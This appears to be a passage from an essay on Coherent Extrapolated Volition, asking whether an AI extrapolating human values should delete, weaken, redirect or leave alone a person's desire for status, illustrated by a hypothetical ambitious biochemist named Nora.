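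The first participant then asked why wanting high status in a small group should count as a legitimate part of human value rather than an error like insensitivity to numbers. Most people aren't a thousand times as concerned about a thousand people suffering as about one, and this tendency presumably evolved too. If some evolved tendencies are errors, the desire for status could be one of them.

Someone proposed that CEV should treat the zero-sum parts of social life as errors. The first participant doubted that this had much to do with what an individual should value, which seems right, because a wish can conflict with other people's wishes without being a mistake. Another suggestion was that status matters little in the larger scheme of things. A critic answered that this argument can make anything seem pointless, and that low status causes many people deep-rooted pain. The first participant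 conceded that the general question was unresolved. Another participant thought no simple rule could answer it, because deciding which drives to keep amounts to working out everything a person values.

The comparison with numbers suggests a limited test, which is whether a desire conflicts with the person's own beliefs. Someone who believes that every life matters equally, but would pay no more to save a thousand people than to save ten, is contradicting that belief. Nora's wish to be the best biochemist involves no such contradiction unless she also believes, for example, that nobody should care who makes a discovery. The test can therefore show that the desire for rank is an error in particular people, but not that it is an error in everyone.

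### Four ways to treat the desire

A theory or an AI doesn't have to choose between leaving Nora's ambition alone and removing it completely.

| Treatment | What Nora keeps | What she loses | Conflict over rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the desire | Her other interests and skills | Pride, rivalry and whatever depended on them | Ends if everyone loses the desire |
| Weaken it | Most of her character | Some of her drive | Remains, but people give up less for rank |
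| Redirect it | Her energy and love of striving | The prize she was pursuing | Depends on the new object |
| Keep it, but take no collective action on it | Her whole character | Any help in getting ahead of others | Continues between people |

Even slightly weakening the desire for rank, instead of removing it, could have large effects. If Nora only just prefers working in the laboratory on Sundays to staying home, a little less ambition could make her stop, while a more driven colleague would hardly change. Redirecting the desire, as in a reformed amour-propre or a competitive game, preserves more of what made her life exciting. This suits someone who mainly wanted respect or a struggle, but not someone who specifically wants to be the best biochemist.

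The last treatment best protects Nora's identity, because she can go on competing and remains the same person even if her wish goes unmet. It resembles laundering preferences, since her wish has no weight in the collective result, but it doesn't require anyone to pretend that she lacks it.

### Outgrowing envy

One reply to the identity objection is that people already lose such desires without becoming someone else. At 15, Nora couldn't bear a classmate getting better marks. At 40 she laughs about it, and she doesn't think she has become a different person. If she could outgrow that envy, she could presumably outgrow her rivalry with Osaka and still be Nora.

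A person's concerns can change greatly over time. Someone who kept 95% of their concerns each year and never recovered the rest would have about 36% of the original ones after 20 years. Most people would still regard this as one life, so the size of a change can't be the only reason people object to it.

The counter-reply is that Nora outgrew her envy gradually and had some control over how it happened. She could notice what she was losing, keep the changes she liked and resist the others. If someone else corrected her desires, she would have no such chance, even if the result were the same. Voorhoeve likewise thinks it matters whether coercion or damage to a person's thinking caused a change in their preferences.

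This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because few people decide to outgrow envy. Most who outgrow it get tired, have children or find work that suits them, and notice years later that they no longer care. Slowness isn't enough either, since someone could secretly drug Nora a little each day. It matters more whether she could have found out what was changing her and done something about it.

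An extrapolation could try to respect this by predicting how Nora would change if she directed her own growth over many years. But predicting that she will one day agree isn't the same as having her agreement now. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would give humanity time to grow up rather than decide its future, and he felt no obligation to change his opinions if CEV disagreed with him. On that approach, the AI could provide security and equal respect and let Nora decide what to do about her ambition. Over the next 20 years, she might lose interest in competing with the Osaka laboratory, or she might get the result first.
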